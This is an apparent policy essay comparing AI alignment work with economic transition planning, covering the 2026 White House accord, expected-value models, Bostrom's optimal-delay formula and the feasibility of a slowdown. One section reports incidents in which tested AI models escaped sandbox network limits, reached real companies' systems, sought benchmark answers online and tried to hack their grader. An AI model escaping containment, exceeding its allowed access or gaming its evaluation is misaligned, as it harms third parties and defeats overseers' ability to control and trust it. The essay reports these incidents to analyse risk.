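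In 2023, when extinction was often in the news, institutions addressed both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, after a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four discussions of risks were on subjects related to existential danger. These examples don't show what institutions would have done if people had talked less about extinction.

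There seems to be no comparable count of the money or staff devoted to each agenda in 2025 or 2026 either. AI companies' alignment work is hard to separate from their other research. On the economic side, the total depends on whether it includes all unemployment insurance, which runs to tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, or only the few people designing institutions for a world without wages. Even good totals wouldn't show whether one agenda took money from the other. That would require knowing what donors and governments would otherwise have funded.

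Legislative time is probably the scarcest resource that AI safety and economic planning share. A committee that spends the spring on AI testing rules has less time to work on a wealth fund. But one bill can cover both, and voters who worry about their jobs may support a politician who also wants safety rules.

### What the White House chose to cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check these controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) noted that it sets no common auditor or testing method.

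Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) described a charter concerned mainly with security and infrastructure. The Force will also consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches.

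In a separate project, the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* will combine public and private data to study how AI changes productivity and the demand for jobs and skills. The department names 41 founding partners but does not state a budget.

| Subject | Accord | Force, as reported | Workforce Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing | Internal controls and outside audits | Standards for advanced models | Not covered |
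| Cyberattacks and biological threats | Monitoring by the companies | Risks to power, water, finance and other systems | Not covered |
| Jobs and skills | Not covered | Not among the listed topics | Research |
| Replacing lost income | Not covered | Not among the listed topics | Not among the listed topics |
| Public ownership of AI | Not covered | Not among the listed topics | Not among the listed topics |

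Safety got a presidential ceremony and a task force with senior officials, while jobs got a research project. This fits the distraction claim, but the administration's wish to stay ahead explains it at least as well. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that didn't want to slow the companies would have reason to avoid both binding safety rules and new taxes on AI profits.

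The Force could still take up economic questions. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Hubbard and Pardue want it to coordinate help for workers across government and business. The Force could recommend better data on job losses or a larger wage insurance program, but Congress would have to approve new taxes and a public wealth fund.

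## When each ordering is justified

The Super Intelligence Force, Congress, the AI companies and funders will all have to decide which recommendations to put first. The right order depends on six things people still disagree about.

| Variable | Alignment should come first if | The economic transition should come first if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophic misalignment | It is high and research can lower it | It is low, or research can't change it |
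| Timelines | Superintelligence will arrive before economic reforms can take effect | Reforms have time to take effect |
| What extra effort achieves | Alignment research can still use more people and money | Alignment research has enough, and few people work on the economic question |
| Later repair of economic mistakes | Aligned AI can fix them, and its owners will let it | The mistakes are permanent |
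| Early deadlines | Economic decisions can wait | The chance to share ownership or limit power will soon pass |
| Effect of economic conditions on safety | It is weak | Hardship or rivalry makes catastrophe much more likely |

The order depends on more than one row. For example, a high chance of misalignment is a reason to fund alignment research only if the research would lower that chance.

### A scenario in numbers

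The S×F model can quantify some of these variables. For illustration, suppose people have a 50% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe (S = 0.5) and, if they do, their future would be worth 20% of the best feasible one (F = 0.2).

If a unit of effort adds one percentage point to S, it gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the same effort adds one point to F, it gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so transition work is better. But if superintelligence arrives so soon that 90% of transition work comes too late, transition work gains only 0.0005, less than the 0.002 from raising S. The table gives other cases.

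| Assumptions | Gain from safety work | Gain from transition work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point of either | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | Transition |
| Short timelines waste 90% of transition work | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | Safety |
| Short timelines, but transition work also adds one point to S | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | Transition |
| Short timelines, and safety work adds only a fifth of a point | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | Transition |
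| Long timelines, but later AI repairs 80% of economic mistakes | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | Safety |
| Long timelines, but S is only 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | Safety |

Transition work leads again in the third row, but this rests on the demanding assumption that a unit of transition work prevents catastrophe as well as a unit of safety work does. A treaty that calmed an arms race might do that, but a larger unemployment benefit probably wouldn't. Transition work would have to add about three-quarters of a point to S to match safety work here, while the earlier example of preventing an economic collapse added only half a point.

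People who are unsure about timelines can average the first two rows. If short timelines are as likely as long ones, transition work gains 0.00275 on average, which is still more than safety work gains. Safety work is better only if the chance of short timelines is above two-thirds.

The table leaves out deadlines, which can justify doing the less valuable task first. Suppose a foundation can pay for one unit of work this year and another next year. Safety work gains 0.002 and transition work only 0.001, because later AI will repair most economic mistakes. Safety work keeps 90% of its value if delayed a year, but transition work loses all of it, because the law it supports can pass only this year. Starting with safety gains 0.002 in total, while starting with the transition gains 0.001 + 0.0018 = 0.0028.

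### The conditions for each ordering

The survival-first view is justified when people can still lower a substantial risk of misalignment and can safely leave the main economic decisions until later. Short timelines strengthen the case for it, since most economic reforms would come too late. Someone who holds this view also has to expect that whoever controls aligned AI will use it to correct an unfair economy. Without that expectation, high confidence that alignment research will succeed would be a reason to start planning the economy that follows.

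The transition-first view is justified only if at least one of three things is true. The first is that extra safety work would achieve very little, either because alignment is nearly solved or because nobody knows how to make progress. The second is that the chance to share ownership or limit power is about to pass. The third is that economic conditions affect safety so strongly that helping workers, or reducing rivalry between companies, is among the best ways to prevent a catastrophe. The belief that job losses will come before superintelligence is a good reason to provide relief, but it isn't enough to justify planning the long-term settlement first.

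Working on alignment and economic planning at the same time is justified when each includes some work that can't wait, or when the first few people on a neglected problem achieve far more than the next few on a crowded one. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a whole society, which has tax officials as well as machine learning researchers.

Slowing AI development makes sense when alignment and economic planning are both limited more by time than by money. People would also have to use the extra time well, and the slowdown would have to hold without causing worse problems than it prevented.

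### What the 2026 incidents show about misalignment

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, measured how well they could exploit software weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get past the test's network restrictions and reach a machine with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the benchmark's solutions.

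In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei interprets the incident as a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and trying to hack into the program that graded them. He worries that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

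Anthropic has had problems similar to OpenAI's. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude left what was supposed to be a sealed environment and reached the systems of three real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has documented further unauthorized online actions by both companies' models, so one company's carelessness can't explain all of these incidents.

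These incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make their most capable models do what they intend. They also show that developers can fail to contain a model even while testing its ability to attack computers.

These accounts are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. OpenAI says its models were extremely focused on solving the benchmark, so their behavior served the task they had been given. The models included a version with reduced refusals, so OpenAI had weakened one of the usual safeguards for the test. None of the accounts shows a model pursuing power for its own sake, but a superintelligence that pursued an ordinary task with the same disregard for limits could still do enormous harm.

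A rough calculation shows how much the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose a person is 30% confident that aligning superintelligence is very hard. She thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if alignment is very hard, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because early systems often fail in ways that engineers later fix. Her confidence should then rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%, which is a meaningful change but still leaves her thinking that alignment probably isn't very hard.

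Developers' assessments are more hopeful. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

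Mowshowitz values the risk reports that AI companies publish because they often contain alarming or embarrassing details. But he thinks a company could write one that met the rules and revealed little. The reports also assess current models, so a finding that today's safeguards work would be reassuring about next year's models but much less so about a system that understood the safeguards better than its developers did.

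Amodei thinks slowing down to study alignment made little sense in 2023, when it would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, an extra alignment researcher can achieve more now than a few years ago, because the failures that need explaining, such as these incidents, happen in systems people can examine. That greater return on effort supports the survival-first view more than the incidents alone do.

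### Fast research and slow adoption

People who work at AI companies expect rapid progress. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. By September, Amodei thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its successor without people, was still not possible in late November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

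By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, predicts that transformative economic effects will take decades. It separates three processes that move at different speeds: inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and getting people and organizations to adopt those applications. The essay considers the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expects people and organizations to stay in control of advanced AI. It describes this as the median outcome and acknowledges that it isn't certain.

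The signatories can see unpublished models, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they work in a small industry where many colleagues share their expectations, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will use it. The events of 2026 are evidence against expecting slow progress in AI research, but they are weaker evidence about adoption.

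The two forecasts are partly compatible. By 2030 an AI company might have a system that could design its successor, while most town halls still process building permits much as they do now. In that case, the danger from misalignment would come before mass unemployment. Alignment and limits on who controls the most capable AI would be urgent, while replacing most workers' wages could wait.

Research might instead stall while employers adopt existing AI throughout their offices, and many people would then lose their jobs without superintelligence ever arriving. In that case, putting survival first would have delayed useful economic policy for nothing.

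*AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A limit on who may train advanced models could prevent a takeover if AI becomes superintelligent, but only raise prices if it doesn't. The paper recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source. This favors measures such as incident reporting and reliable benefit payments, which would be useful in either case.

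### Jobs so far

AI hasn't yet caused large job losses. *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a Hindustan Times editorial from the first half of 2026, reports that employment in rich countries is near its highest level ever and finds no evidence in labor-market data that AI has destroyed many jobs. The exception is a shortage of openings for new graduates, especially programmers.

A shortage of openings may not show up clearly in total employment. A firm that usually hires 20 junior programmers a year can hire only five without laying anyone off, and the 15 people it didn't hire may find worse jobs elsewhere. High interest rates and other factors can also stop firms from hiring, so the shortage is weak evidence about AI until researchers compare occupations that use AI a lot with those that don't.

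Forecasts are far more dramatic than what has happened so far. In the Korea Times commentary *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher reports his group's estimate that up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation, which doesn't mean they will be lost. He also expects little growth from AI. He says manufacturing and professions such as law and banking make up about 20% of the economy, so even if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20%.

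If AI took many jobs but produced little growth, governments would have more people to support and not much more money. The survival-first hope that abundance will later make generous policy affordable would then fail, even if alignment succeeded. The commentator thinks that high debt and the unpopularity of tax increases will leave governments less and less able to compensate workers.

Small losses can also have large political effects. Trade with China, which Hubbard and Pardue compare with AI, put perhaps two million Americans out of work between 1999 and 2011, according to Hindustan Times. That is no more than a typical month of layoffs in the United States, yet it helped elect Donald Trump. Seven in ten Americans already think AI will make it harder for people to find work.

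Today's labor market therefore gives little reason for an emergency program for mass unemployment. But it provides almost no evidence about whether people should limit concentrated ownership before AGI, since the chance to do so could pass while nearly everyone still has a job.

### What slowing down would buy

Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them more thoroughly.

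Anthropic has tried a small version of this. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

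These transfers show that a slowdown can provide people as well as time, because engineers who would have made the next model more capable can work on making it safer. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and fixing security problems isn't the same as solving alignment.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after AGI is built but before it is widely deployed. Once researchers have the system, he thinks they will make very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

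A pause that late would suit safety researchers better than economic planners, because by then everyone would know who had won and it would be too late to bargain over shares. The best time to pause therefore depends partly on which problem people most want to solve with it.

The effects of a slowdown also depend on what people slow. Amodei wants to limit improvements to the most capable models. This would delay some job losses but not others, because employers could keep replacing workers with existing models. China's government has instead urged companies to adopt AI without laying off workers, according to Hindustan Times. That protects wages for a while but gives alignment researchers no extra time.

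If a slowdown in the illustrative scenario cut the share of transition work that is wasted from 90% to 50%, the gain from a unit of transition work would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0025, slightly more than the 0.002 from a unit of safety work. Extra time could also make safety work more effective. Both kinds of work would then produce larger gains, and the choice between them would matter less.

### What delay costs people alive now

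About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares developing it to a risky operation for a fatal illness. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but he assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would extend that to about 1,400 years.

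If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This assumes people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay in years is then:

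delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(m₀ + *r*) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk if people launch now, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is *r*, which is −ln(1 − *g*) if the risk falls by a proportion *g* each year. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, *r* is 0.223 and the best delay is 3.2 years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the formula recommends no delay. It gives these results:

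| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Even here, the answer depends on how much extra safety work reduces the risk. In the model, when the risk is 20% or more and safety work at least halves it every year, the best delay is between one and five years, which is broadly similar to what Amodei wants. When safety progress is slow and the risk is moderate, launching at once is best because waiting reduces the risk too little.

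The model probably overstates how many lives a short delay would lose. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. A one-year delay would therefore save more people alive today than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. That threshold would be even lower if superintelligence didn't prevent almost all deaths immediately, for example because of the time needed for trials and manufacturing. The 2.5% rate is more reasonable for delays of decades, because people alive now would be older.

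Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. But Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he doubts he will reach 65 if the race continues, and that he finds the case for speeding up abhorrent.

As in Jones's model, poor people have more reason to gamble only if they share in the benefits, and Bostrom leaves out most questions about who gets what. Suppose superintelligence could extend a poor person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, but she has only a 30% chance of getting the treatment. She could then expect 46 more years after a successful launch, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 33%, if treatment were certain, to 13%. If the treatment offered 1,400 years, the limit would fall only from 97% to about 91%. When the benefits are modest, economic policy helps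 determine whether poor people should want AI sooner.

Counting future generations would make waiting look much better. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and he warns in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. For humanity's long-term survival, the main risk of delay is that some other catastrophe happens first. Binder (2021) examines this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If a year's wait raised the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, and other existential risks came to 0.1% a year, waiting would clearly be worthwhile.

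### Whether a slowdown would hold

In their letter, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic in a crisis.

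A leading company can slow down alone by giving up some of its advantage. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. That also means the pause can't last long, since by his estimate whichever company leads is only a few months ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause of this kind, and the company kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. OpenAI also supported the idea of pacing. It said in a statement to CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

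A law could slow all American companies at once. Amodei thinks a complete stop is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would let regulators block unsafe models, and he would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The waiting period wouldn't apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. Four to six such periods would cause about a year of delay, if companies couldn't make up the time elsewhere.

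Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the tests and audits will have enough force. The leading companies already test their models, and a test slows nothing down unless somebody has to act on a bad result. He also says the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit haven't seen everything an employee would, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. If evaluators can't see how a company trains its models, they can't confirm that it is waiting.

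Other critics want stronger rules. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for some kind of law. But Trump has rejected a slowdown, and a bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

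An agreement with China would be harder still. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The proposal gave some grounds for suspicion because it combined the slowdown with limits on chip exports. The US and Chinese governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is the kind of tool the employees asked governments to build, though it can't verify a pause.

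Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If governments exempted military projects, AI development might continue with less oversight and more emphasis on weapons. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended. People who thought an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one when it was needed. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, and several of them depend on the pause's design.

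At present the evidence supports preparing for a slowdown more than relying on one. Governments can train inspectors and learn to monitor large data centers before they agree on a limit. Neither economic planners nor alignment researchers should assume that the world will get an extra two years.

### A researcher, a ministry and a foundation

The best use of effort also depends on who is making it, because people and institutions have very different skills and powers.

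Suppose an alignment researcher's next few years of work would gain 0.002, as in the scenario. If she retrained in tax policy, she might achieve only a tenth of what an experienced economist would, which would be 0.0005 even with long timelines. She should therefore stay in alignment, even though the scenario's first row favors transition work. She would have a reason to switch if her research stopped producing results or helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

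Her choice of project matters too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because developers who care mainly about their own survival would rationally accept larger risks than humanity should. A company that learned to halve a risk might respond by launching earlier. Research that helps outsiders check whether a model is safe, or whether it secretly obeys one person, would be harder to misuse in this way and would also help protect against concentrated power.

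A finance ministry should usually put economic planning first, even if its officials believe that misalignment is the greater danger. They know how to assess taxes and pay benefits, and they can do little to align a neural network. The ministry can fund safety research, but if the leading AI companies are in other countries, even a large grant might have little influence on how they train their models.

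The ministry can choose policies that would be worth having even if AGI came late or never. Wage insurance, for example, helps a worker whether she lost her old job to AI, a recession or foreign competition. Hindustan Times reports that such insurance can eventually pay for itself by helping workers find better jobs, and that Denmark's job-search and retraining programs have shortened unemployment.

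The editorial also recommends taxing land, natural resources and unusually high corporate profits. These taxes fall mainly on income that owners would receive without extra work or investment. The government would already have a way to collect a share if AI made a few companies enormously profitable, and the tax system would be better even if it didn't. The Oxford commentator in The Korea Times recommends cheaper housing and better transport so that people can move to where the jobs are, which would help even without AGI.

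By contrast, a dividend that depends on huge AI profits pays little if the profits never come, and even proposing one can do harm. When a South Korean presidential adviser suggested a citizens' dividend from AI businesses, the country's stock market fell by 5% and he backtracked. A ministry that is unsure about timelines should therefore adopt the generally useful measures now and draft the more radical ones for later, unless it has reason to think AI's owners will soon be strong enough to block them.

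Economic measures can also affect the pace of AI. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centers and laws that make layoffs harder would probably slow AI progress slightly. A ministry considering such a tax should ask whether it wants that effect as well as the revenue.

A foundation has the most freedom, since it can pay alignment researchers, economists or campaigners. It should compare what the next grant would achieve in each field, and repeat the comparison as it gives. Suppose the first safety grant gains 0.002, the second gains half as much as the first, the third gains a third as much as the first, and so on. Grants for the transition shrink in the same way, but the first gains only 0.001. If the foundation has six grants to make, giving four to safety and two to the transition gains about 0.0057, while giving all six to safety gains 0.0049, even though safety work started out twice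 as valuable.

The foundation should also track what other funders are doing. If governments and AI companies began spending heavily on alignment, the next alignment grant would probably achieve less, and the foundation could move money to neglected economic questions, such as how to keep AI ownership from becoming permanently concentrated. If a new method made alignment research much more productive, the foundation should move money from economic questions to alignment.

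Grants for time-sensitive work may have to come first. A team that drafts limits on the control of advanced AI can be useful to the Congress that meets in January 2027, but it might have nobody to advise once one company or government has gained a large lead in AI.
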